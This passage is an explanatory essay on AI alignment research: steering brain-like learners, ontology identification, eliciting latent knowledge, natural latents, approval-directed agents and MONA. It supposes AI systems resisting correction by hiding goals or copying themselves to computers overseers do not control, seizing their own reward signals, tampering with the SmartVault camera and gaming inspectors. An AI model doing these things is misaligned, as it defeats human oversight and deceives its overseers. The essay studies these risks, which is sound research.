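He also points to wiring that looks random at a small scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, or about 0.16 bits per granule cell, which is too little to specify each cell's connections individually. A short genetic rule could still produce a regular pattern, but genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a comparable structure. If the mixing is random, the next layer of cells has to learn how to use the result.

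An essay in Asterisk cites indirect evidence for the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects most of the specific innate rules to be. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, and the error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. This reward depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, as the theory would predict. The essay still describes the theory's details as far from validated.

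The most detailed objections come from a commenter on the post about learning from scratch:

- Sensory areas of the cortex contain orderly maps, which are similar in species that diverged as much as 64 million years ago.
- Connections between layers of the cortex follow specific patterns, so the mixing there isn't random.
- Even in animals that have never seen anything, because experimenters kept their eyelids closed, neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to edges at particular angles.
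- Edges have existed for as long as eyes have, so one would expect evolution to give the cortex a head start with them.

Byrnes replies that he doesn't claim every area of the cortex is identical. He counts differences in thickness and wiring as innate settings of a learning algorithm. A built-in preference for certain patterns is also compatible with learning from scratch. Image-recognition networks, for instance, are often designed to favour patterns among neighbouring pixels, but they still start with random weights. He argues that random mixing would prevent evolution's head start, though his argument holds only where the mixing really is random.

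The finding about closed eyelids is the hardest for him to explain. A footnote in the post suggests a possible answer, that learning can begin before birth. Waves of activity cross the retina before the eyes open and might serve as artificial training data. If so, the neurons could have learned about edges without seeing any. This would reconcile the finding with the hypothesis but make the hypothesis harder to test, since any skill present at birth could have been learned beforehand.

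An earlier version of Byrnes's series put 96 percent of the brain in the learning part. In 2024 he removed the thalamus and pallidum from that part and lowered the figure to "more than 90 percent". He is unsure how many neuroscientists would agree with him. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably reject the hypothesis, because they think the mind has many innate specialised modules.

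The consequences depend on what is innate. An inborn detector for edges would show that parts of the cortex have some initial content, but it wouldn't help the genome reward human flourishing. Turner notes that his argument doesn't strictly require a cortex that learns from scratch. An inborn module for detecting cheats would damage both accounts much more, because the genome would then have a fixed place from which to reward or punish an abstract social judgement. The commenter eventually accepted that a program that learns from scratch could work much like the brain, though perhaps more slowly.

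### Giving a goal to a machine that is still learning

Byrnes expects designers of brain-like AI to face the same problem as the genome. He calls such a system a "steered optimizer". Programmers write a learning algorithm that builds a world model, makes plans and acts. A second program monitors the learner as it runs and sends it signals, as the Steering Subsystem does in the brain. The learner may have only one very long training run, during which it becomes more capable and harder to understand.

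It would be simpler to write the goal into the code. Suppose the designer wants the machine to make paperclips. When the program starts, its world model is empty, so the code has no paperclip concept to refer to. The designer has to wait until the concept forms and then install the goal. Byrnes suggests three ways to do it:

- A program or a person sends rewards, and the learner looks for whatever in its world model predicts them. This resembles the rewards that managers give for reaching subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning, except that the designer doesn't know which concept the learner will settle on.
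- A person finds the concept inside the learner and edits the goal directly.
- The learner has an input for spoken commands, and whatever concepts a command activates become its goals.

Byrnes is sceptical of relying on direct editing, although it sounds the most precise method. He argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) that some learned knowledge, such as the habits of a charismatic salesperson, may be hard to describe. A world model would also have millions of entries, each of which might need careful study. It would keep changing, so designers would have to pause the machine repeatedly, while a less careful competitor let its own run at full speed. These changes could even make an installed goal lose its meaning.

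A spoken command works only if the learner has already formed the right concept and connected it to the right words. The command must also activate that concept without activating others. "Make paperclips" could activate the concept of a person giving an order as well as the concept of a paperclip, and the designer would want only the paperclip concept to become a goal.

Byrnes doesn't claim that all of this applies to today's language models. They acquire most of their abilities by imitating human text, and he accepts that they arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way. But he thinks imitation can't produce a machine that works things out as independently as human societies do, and that a machine with that ability will need a reward function. Many AI researchers disagree. Asterisk notes that Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn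 out to be enough for general intelligence.

### Steering that the learner sees coming

Rewards can change what a learner wants, and a learner with a good world model can foresee this. Byrnes compares such a learner to a person who avoids an addictive drug. The person has never taken the drug and doesn't crave it, but expects that taking it would cause a craving. Trying it is a bad plan given what the person wants now, such as health and a steady job. So the person never takes it, and the craving never develops because the brain never produces the reward.

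Byrnes imagines an alien who designed the human brain to make people take a particular drug. The alien built in a circuit that recognises the drug and makes it rewarding. This works on anyone who tries the drug once, but it fails on people who understand its effects and stay away. Staying away is a way of managing one's own future rewards, and Byrnes thinks nearly every productivity trick is a more ordinary example.

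An overseer could try to reward the learner for thinking about an action before taking it. The brain already does this to some extent, since Thought Assessors respond to imagined events. But they learn mainly from reactions that have already happened, so they may respond weakly to an experience unlike any the brain has had before.

A capable AI could treat its programmers' corrections the way a cautious person treats the drug. At present, when developers dislike an agent's behaviour, they turn the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* argues that this routine will work until an AI plans well enough to foresee the correction and treat it as a problem to avoid. An AI that expected its programmers to change its goal could hide what it was trying to do, or copy itself to a computer they didn't control.

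Byrnes doesn't think every capable AI would do this. The danger comes from preferences about the future, especially the distant future, because being switched off or edited would prevent the AI from bringing about the future it wants. An AI without such preferences would have less reason to resist, but he expects it to achieve too little to compete with one that has them. People have preferences about the future alongside other kinds, and he hopes an AI could too, though nobody has worked out how to build one.

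A learner that valued its rewards for their own sake would seek the steering signals instead of avoiding them, but it would also have a reason to take control of the signals and give itself the maximum reward. Byrnes would prefer to make the learner want whatever its programmers intend. For that, it first has to form a concept of their intentions, and the rewards have to attach to that concept and not to a similar one, such as the programmers' approval.

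## The diamond maximizer and goals the learner cannot represent

Human flourishing and the intentions of programmers are vague goals, but a precise goal can also be hard to install in a machine. *Diamond maximizer*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a thought experiment in which a machine with practically unlimited computing power has one order, to make as much diamond as possible. A carbon atom, defined as a nucleus with six protons, counts as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The machine's score is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in this state. Even with the goal defined this way, Arbital treats writing such a program as an unsolved problem.

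A learner cannot follow the order to maximize diamonds if its model does not represent atoms. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that could be producing its sensory input and gives more weight to the ones that predict it well. One of these programs may contain a detailed simulation of the world, including its diamonds. But the programmers can interpret only the program's output, a stream of predicted camera images, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in the simulation. They could tell the machine to maximize images of diamonds, but then it could take over its own camera and feed it pictures of diamonds.

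Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* is named after the general difficulty. An ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. Programmers may not know how the machine's model represents diamonds, as in Turner's example of the trees, or even what diamonds ultimately consist of.

### A machine that knows only atoms

Suppose the programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, and they build a machine that models only universes made of indivisible atoms. It represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. A short function can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours.

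Then the machine observes the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would continue to value diamonds. The machine can't reach that conclusion because it has no hypotheses about nuclei. The simplest hypothesis that still fits its observations is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the machine's camera. So the machine tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it infers outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do to the carbon in our universe.

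Letting the machine consider other kinds of universe doesn't help if the counting function stays the same. The function counts no type-6 objects in a universe of nuclei and electrons, so every such universe scores zero whatever the machine does. The machine's choices then depend entirely on the remote possibility that indivisible carbon atoms exist.

Today's programmers know about nuclei and quantum fields, but physicists may yet find something more fundamental. According to Arbital, the problem is also likely to appear long before a machine discovers new physics. A practical machine would model the world at several levels, reasoning about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which would be enough to break the counting function.

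Even a good translation of the goal can leave a choice open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons can't have meant to include it in "diamond" or to leave it out. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. The facts about chimpanzee brains may be clear, but people still have to decide how much those facts matter.

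A machine in doubt could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them. If its model defines programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, then once it learns that carbon atoms have parts, it can no longer identify programmers or diamonds.

### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent faces an "ontological crisis", in the words of de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, when it replaces the model in which its goal is defined. De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and look up its value there. If the translation is uncertain, the agent takes the average:

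new value of s = sum over old states o of φ(o | s) × old value of o

Here φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o.

To find φ, the procedure searches for a pair of translations, one from the new model to the old and one back, so that each model can stand in for the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also compares what the two models predict the sensors will show. It looks for the pair with the smallest total mismatch.

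In a made-up example, a machine has two buttons. "Make" replaces whatever is in a chamber with a diamond, and "burn" replaces it with soot. The old model has two states, soot and diamond, and diamond is worth 1. The new model distinguishes light diamonds, made of ordinary carbon, from heavy ones made of carbon-14. "Make" produces each kind half the time.

| New state | Camera shows | Old state | New value |
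|---|---|---|---|
| Soot | Black powder | Soot | 0 |
| Light diamond | Clear stone | Diamond | 1 |
| Heavy diamond | Clear stone | Diamond | 1 |

Suppose the chamber contains a heavy diamond and someone presses "make". The heavy diamond translates to "diamond". The old model predicts that "make" produces a diamond, which translates back to "half light, half heavy", and the new model predicts the same. All the other comparisons match too, so the total mismatch is zero. The machine keeps making both kinds of diamond.

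De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's old model has four squares, but it discovers that there are five. The best translation found in ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The right end keeps its value of 1 and the other squares get 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the goal.

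The procedure gives heavy diamonds full value because they look the same as ordinary ones and respond to the buttons in the same way. It can't determine whether they should count, because the old goal records that diamond is worth 1 but not why. Counting them might suit someone who wants drill bits but not someone who wants jewellery, since the carbon-14 in them is radioactive.

The procedure also cannot mark a new state as having no counterpart in the old model. The probabilities for each new state must add up to 1, so even a state that resembles no old one gets a value. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also requires programmers to state the original goal in a model they understand, which is difficult if the machine learned its first model from experience.

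### Wanting ghosts to be happy

Human world models raise the same difficulty. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out that people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as trees and other people's happiness. Statisticians call these latent variables. A person wants a friend to be happy, not just look happy, and may also care about strangers they will never meet.

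Wentworth considers an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a remote country. People rank such a world low if they notice a news photo of a mass grave, but otherwise they miss the killing. The AI may learn from this that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because people can't foresee all the consequences of an action. Some actions may not even fit into their world model, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern person's.

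Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. There are probably no ghosts, so nothing in an accurate model corresponds to this goal. The AI makes bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but the goal may have no meaning in the AI's own model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables refer to, and what "refer" means here.

Wentworth thinks some concepts, such as "tree", are unlike "ghost". Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so examining one tree helps predict what others are like. An alien with a very different model could notice that pattern too.

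A commenter on the post objects to the search for a general formula. People often find out that something they valued doesn't exist, and then revise their concepts and goals. The commenter thinks an AI should learn how people would want to make such revisions, rather than apply a translation someone else has chosen. This would help with ghosts and heavy diamonds, but the AI would first have to represent "how people would want to revise their goals", which is harder to define than "diamond".

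### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

An overseer who can't find the right variable in the machine's model could train the machine to answer questions about it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this idea for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos they would rate highly. Some of those actions might let the diamond disappear and make the camera show a false image.

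The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the false image. So Christiano and colleagues add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" finds the diamond in the predictor's model and translates its position into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

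| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a false image | "No" | "Yes" |

People can reliably label only the first two cases, and both reporters give the same answers in those cases. If a case of the third kind gets into the training data by mistake, people will label it "yes" and training will favour the human simulator.

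Christiano and colleagues tried to find a penalty that would count only against the human simulator, and found a possible counterexample to each:

- Penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, which seems complicated. But if the predictor's model is large and unfamiliar enough, translating it could be more complicated still.
- Penalize computing time. The same problem arises, though Christiano and colleagues see more hope here, because a direct translator could reuse work the predictor has already done.
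- Penalize using results from late in the predictor's calculation, such as the finished video. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and then decides whether to steal the diamond. As soon as the camera is compromised, it is clear what a person will believe, but not yet whether the diamond will be stolen. The human simulator can therefore answer first.

These worst-case arguments show only that the methods don't rule out a human simulator, not that ordinary training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the mismatch between human and machine models to be as tidy as the one between atoms and quantum fields. They worry more about "messy" models whose parts don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. In 2021 they couldn't say whether such mismatches made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

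### When the person lacks the concept

The subordinate can also have a concept that the overseer lacks. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer someone's goal from their behaviour.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way in will conclude that she prefers fast food.

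Rane and colleagues turned this into three mazes in which some walls have passable gaps. Someone who doesn't notice the gaps can reach the preferred goal in only one maze. Each theory about Alice in the story predicts a different set of destinations.

| Theory about Alice | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the shortcuts | Bakery | Bakery | Bakery |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know them | Bakery | Restaurant | Restaurant |
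| Prefers the restaurant | Restaurant | Restaurant | Restaurant |
| *What she does* | Bakery | Restaurant | Restaurant |

A program that considers only Alice's preferences leaves out the second theory. It has to choose between the first, which fits one maze, and the third, which fits two, so it concludes with high confidence that she prefers the restaurant. A program that also considers what she might not have noticed gets the right answer.

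Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70 percent correctly identified the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 percent in three easier cases. Across the four cases, people's judgments correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that considered both, and at 0.76 with those of the program that considered only preferences. Four cases are too few to say much about the size of that difference. The researchers also told the program exactly which feature a person might overlook, whereas a real city would have countless candidates.

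Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue more generally in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone tries to align their values. The maze result supports the narrower claim that a program can misread a person's values if it ignores which concepts the person is using.

### Why different minds might share concepts

The alien who recognises trees is an example of a more hopeful idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth discusses in the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022). The hypothesis is that many different minds in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts, because those concepts are useful for prediction. If so, an overseer's concept may well have a counterpart in the subordinate's model.

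Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a counterpart must exist. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, such as the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. Each uses latent variables that explain everything the two observations have in common. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

1. Once its value is known, one observation gives no further information about the other.
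2. Either observation alone is enough to work out its value.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it from either region alone, and once we know it, the positions of the molecules in one region give no information about those in the other.

The theorem states that Alice can be certain her variable is computable from Bob's, whatever variables he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The condition is sufficient because Bob's variables explain everything the two regions have in common, including their temperature. It is necessary because Bob might use the complete state of either region as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each region alone.

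The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually, but not always, give the same answer. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's answer, compared with 1 bit for an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

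Diamond is probably a good candidate for a natural latent, because every fragment of a diamond has the same crystal structure. Human flourishing looks like a worse candidate, since nobody could work out what it is from a single example, such as a wedding.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts in neural networks, and can sometimes merge separately trained networks successfully.

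The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the overseer still has to find out which of the machine's variables to translate. It also assumes that the two models agree about the chosen observations and that both agents divide the world into the same observations.

### What language models learn from human text

A large language model learns how people use the word "diamond" from text, so nobody has to write a definition into it. This fits a commenter's objection on Arbital's page about ontology identification, which is that the thought experiment makes the problem look harder by tempting programmers to define diamond by hand in a fixed model. A machine that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. It might not need to, because its understanding of the word would probably change along with its other beliefs.

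There is some evidence that language models form general categories early. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that when GPT-2 small, an early language model, learned a new construction during training, its predictions reflected a word's general class before they reflected how that particular word is used. This suggests that the model doesn't just memorise examples first and generalise later, though the study covers only one small model and linguistic categories.

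The match with human concepts is partial. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to list what came to mind for abstract words, sorted the answers into categories such as physical experience, emotion and word association, and compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's answers. In a separate test, models rated how strongly a word relates to things like emotion, colour or morality. The table shows correlations with human answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column estimates how closely two groups of people would match each other.

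| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, first set of words | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing, second set of words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing, the models gave more word associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. They also resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover these aspects of a concept when asked about them, but don't use them the way people do when generating words freely.

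Earlier rating studies also found that models match people more closely in some areas than in others. Chlapanis and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found strong agreement on most dimensions but weaker agreement on the senses and movement. Wang and colleagues (2025) found gaps for abstract concepts, emotion and social life in nine models, though larger models were closer to people.

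These studies don't measure how well a model would pursue a goal. A model could associate "justice" mainly with "court" and "law" and still divide a cake fairly when asked. Also, the human answers for the first set of words were originally in German and the models worked in English, but the second set gave a similar result. The listing experiments mainly show that a model's answers to direct questions about a concept are a poor guide to how it uses the concept elsewhere.

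### Having the concept and aiming at it

A system can have a concept without its behaviour being aimed at the thing the concept describes. Suppose a language model runs a furnace and is trained with a reward for every stone that an inspector accepts as diamond. The model can explain how diamond differs from cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation. If the inspector can't tell them apart, the training may still teach the model to make zirconia. Giving it a better definition of diamond wouldn't change this, because it already knows what diamond is.

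The SmartVault has the same problem. Its predictor may represent the diamond's real position accurately, but the system chooses actions by how people would rate the video. The machine that knew only atoms has the opposite problem. Its behaviour is aimed precisely at its concept of diamond, but nothing in our universe fits that concept.

Researchers need different tests to find out whether a model has a concept and whether it would use that concept to choose a goal. For the first, they can ask the model about the concept or look for it inside the network. Chlapanis and colleagues did both. In Google's Gemma models, they found internal features that track categories such as "social" and "sensorimotor". Strengthening one of these features made the model list more properties of that kind, so the feature can influence what the model writes, but this doesn't show that the model would use it to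 choose a goal.

To find out what a model is aiming for, researchers need a situation in which aiming for the real thing and aiming for its imitation lead to different choices. They could give the furnace model an easy way to make zirconia and a harder way to make diamond, either of which would satisfy the usual inspector, and then test the stones with better instruments. The model must not be able to tell that this batch will get the better test, or it might make real diamonds only for that batch. If no instrument can distinguish the stones, the researchers are in the same position as someone watching the SmartVault's video.

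## Rating each action instead of setting a goal

The inspector in the furnace example judges finished stones. An overseer could instead judge each action before the subordinate takes it. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by Paul Christiano, describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

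This is a form of steering, because Hugh's judgment applies to individual steps. But Arthur predicts most of the ratings, so Hugh has far less to do than the passenger who calls out 18,000 corrections. Arthur also doesn't need to be told the final goal, as long as it can predict how Hugh would rate the next step.

### Running a conference

Christiano's idea is one answer to what he calls the steering problem. Arbital's *The steering problem* assumes programmers already have a machine that predicts, plans and learns as well as a particular human. They must then write a program that uses these abilities to be as useful as that human would be if motivated to help. A helpful human can work unsupervised towards a goal that nobody has defined precisely. Christiano thinks faster computers alone wouldn't give a program this ability.

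His example is an AI that has to organise an academic conference. There are three obvious ways to direct it, and each has a problem:

- The programmers could specify what makes a conference good. The requirements are so many and so varied that writing them all down may be impossible.
- The AI could imitate successful organisers. It would never do better than they do, and it would probably do worse unless it learned which of their habits matter and why.
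- The AI could maximize people's satisfaction with the conference. It would then work towards whatever the evaluation measures. A thorough evaluation would make the conference much more expensive, and a superficial one would produce a conference that is good only by superficial measures.

Suppose Arthur organises the conference instead, and is about to book a hall that wheelchair users can't enter. Nobody listed access as a requirement, but Hugh would rate the booking low if he thought about it, so Arthur looks for another hall. In this way, approval can cover unstated requirements as they come up. This works only if Hugh would notice the problem and Arthur can predict that he would.

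Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage when actions are rated than when an agent is given a goal. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its owners and has a reason to hide the error. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur merely organises a sloppy conference, and people soon notice. Arthur will also switch itself off, or let programmers change its design, whenever Hugh would rate that action highest.

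### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how well Arthur performs. If Arthur finds a winning sacrifice in chess that Hugh would still consider a blunder after long thought, Arthur doesn't play it.

Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit:

- Most of the ratings are hypothetical. One Hugh can oversee many agents, and the Hugh that Arthur imagines can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second.
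- Hugh can rate smaller decisions. Instead of rating a chess move, he can rate Arthur's choice of which line of play to examine next. If each of billions of small decisions reflects careful thought, the whole system can play much better than Hugh.
- Hugh can use help, such as powerful computers, human assistants and hindsight.
- Hugh can become a better overseer in stages, with Arthur's assistance.

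*The steering problem* explains why real-time human oversight would not be enough. A million people can't check the decisions of a trillion machines, and an engineer can't approve each web search as it comes in. Hypothetical ratings avoid both problems. Hugh could train Arthur by rating a small random sample of its actions, while Arthur learns to choose every action as if it were in the sample. Hypothetical ratings help less in Christiano's third example, where a physics undergraduate has to supervise a team of leading physicists, because the student may not understand the work however long he thinks about it.

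Hugh can rate an action without knowing everything, though. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To rate the choice, Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence. If he considers at least as much evidence as the AI does, for at least as long, the AI can choose as well by predicting his rating as by predicting where the diamond is. Judging whether an entire future is good would be much harder, since it could span billions of years and include societies very unlike ours.

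Hugh therefore has to keep up with Arthur as Arthur improves. Christiano later developed the idea of improving the two together into a proposal called iterated amplification. It works roughly like this:

1. Hugh oversees a simple version of Arthur that is less capable than he is.
2. Several copies of this Arthur become Hugh's assistants. They look up evidence, work on parts of a problem and point out flaws. Together, Hugh and the copies can judge actions that Hugh couldn't judge alone.
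3. The team's ratings train a more capable Arthur.
4. Copies of the new Arthur replace the old assistants, and the process repeats.

At each stage, the team only has to understand an agent slightly more capable than the last one. But if one team overlooks a flaw, the next Arthur can learn it, and the next team then relies on that Arthur's advice. Christiano considers it an open question whether such assistance can keep a human well enough informed.

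### A bridge that might collapse

Hugh's choice of rating scale also matters. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur estimates a 1 percent chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

| Action | Bridge would hold (99%) | Bridge would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
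| Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Arthur crosses, because crossing is very probably the best action. The scale treats an unnecessary wait and a fatal collapse as equally bad mistakes.

One solution is to make the ratings reflect how good each outcome is. Suppose Hugh rates a safe crossing at 1, a collapse at 0 and waiting at 0.995 (an invented figure).

| Action | Bridge would hold (99%) | Bridge would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
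|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Wait | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Arthur now waits. With these ratings, it crosses only if it thinks the chance of a collapse is below 0.5 percent.

Hugh could also rate each action by what Arthur knew at the time. Crossing the bridge would then earn a high rating only if Arthur knew it was safe, even if Hugh could see that it would have held. This method requires Hugh to find out what Arthur was thinking, which is easy for a bridge crossing but may be hard for a complicated plan. Christiano recommends combining the two methods.

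When the stakes are high, Christiano would have Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh even if it can predict his answer correctly. Otherwise Arthur would not ask when it wrongly believed it knew the answer.

### How much vocabulary they share

Arthur needs a way to represent "what Hugh would approve of". A machine that can't represent Hugh, such as the diamond maximizer that knew only atoms, could not be approval-directed. Christiano considers three cases.

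In the easiest case, the machine can answer questions in ordinary language. For each possible action, the program queries the machine for the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The programmers can give Arthur a more capable overseer just by describing the new one in the query. Christiano prefers a few hours to unlimited time because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities. For example, Hugh might become convinced he is living in a simulation and care less about the real world.

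At the other extreme, the machine can judge only mathematically exact statements, such as that a certain algorithm produces a certain output. The programmers then have to define Hugh's considered judgment as a calculation. Christiano has proposed such definitions but is hesitant about them.

Christiano thinks the hardest case is a machine that only learns from labelled examples. Hugh rates some actions, possibly long after Arthur took them, and Arthur predicts the rating of each new action. In a small example from his own programming, Christiano had written a function that chose between two methods at each step of a calculation, using a simple rule that worked poorly. He could instead have labelled some situations "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice, or to ask him when it was unsure. He thinks learning from examples is promising but wouldn't rely on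 it when the stakes are high.

Christiano expects real systems to fall between the first two cases, sharing some concepts with their programmers. Language models are fairly close to the first case, although the way they use abstract words only partly matches the way people do.

Approval can't govern the lowest level of a program. A computer moves a number from one storage location to another because the next instruction requires it. If it first had to predict whether Hugh would approve, the prediction would require moving more numbers, and each of those moves would need its own prediction. Goals can't govern this level either, since even the driver who knows the city turns the wheel out of habit. Programmers have to choose these low-level actions in advance or let the system learn habits that usually lead to approved results.

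### Goals inside the predictor

Predicting Hugh's approval is difficult, and Arthur might set goals to do it. For example, Arthur might run a calculation because the result will improve its prediction. Arthur would then be approval-directed on the outside but goal-directed on the inside, and the dangers of goals could return.

Christiano's answer is to make the internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. Hugh could then disapprove of a harmful way of thinking even if he would have been satisfied with the resulting action.

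*Abstract approval-direction* compares this with a simpler design, in which every internal decision serves to produce a highly rated final action. Christiano prefers rating each internal decision, but he doesn't find the simpler design especially worrying. If Arthur considered a bad action because of a mistake in its reasoning, the action would still get a low rating. He doubts that much could go irreversibly wrong inside the agent while it chooses a single action.

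That reply assumes the final rating is reliable and Arthur can affect the world only through the action it has chosen. It is also unclear how a person could rate the internal steps of a large neural network, which mostly don't correspond to decisions a person would recognise. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano says this is probably the most important question for further research and guesses that the answer will depend on how AI develops.

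### Actions that only look good

Hugh may also approve of actions he doesn't understand. If he overrates some of them by mistake, an agent that maximizes his approval will tend to find those actions and take them. Careless ratings then do more harm than a badly organized conference, because a capable Arthur would look for whichever of Hugh's scattered errors let it score highest.

Christiano prefers supervised learning, in which Hugh sees descriptions of real proposed actions. Arthur could learn to propose actions whose descriptions distort Hugh's judgment. Christiano acknowledges that some AI safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw. He again replies by applying approval to Arthur's reasoning. If Hugh disapproves of searching for ways to mislead him, an internally approval-directed Arthur doesn't begin the search. This moves the problem to Hugh's ratings of Arthur's internal steps,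 where he can also make mistakes.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different doubt, which Christiano reports in a comment on Arbital. A system that learns to predict human approval might come to predict approval for whatever maximizes a certain measure of value. If that measure differed even slightly from what people care about, killing the user might maximize it, and the system would then predict that people would approve of the killing.

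Christiano thinks such a prediction would be absurdly wrong, and that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Many imperfect models of human preferences would still lead an agent to ask the user and not manipulate them, which would give people a chance to correct the model.

Ryan Carey replies in the same discussion that this may be true of actions like those people usually take, but not when an agent searches for the action with the highest score. Suppose Arthur considers a million actions, and its predictor wildly overrates ten of them (invented figures). Picking at random, Arthur would choose one of those ten once in 100,000 tries, but if it picks the action with the highest predicted rating, it will probably choose one of them every time.

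Carey's point considerably weakens Christiano's reply. Killing the user is an easy case because almost any predictor would rate it correctly. Overrated actions are more likely to be strange ones no rater has seen, and a more capable Arthur can search through more of them.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method at Google DeepMind. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The method targets hacks that need at least two steps working together, rather than hacks that need only one, because an agent can use an early step to undermine the evaluation of a later one.

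Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximizes

reward for this action + expected rewards for all later actions.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward for this action + the overseer's approval of this action.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

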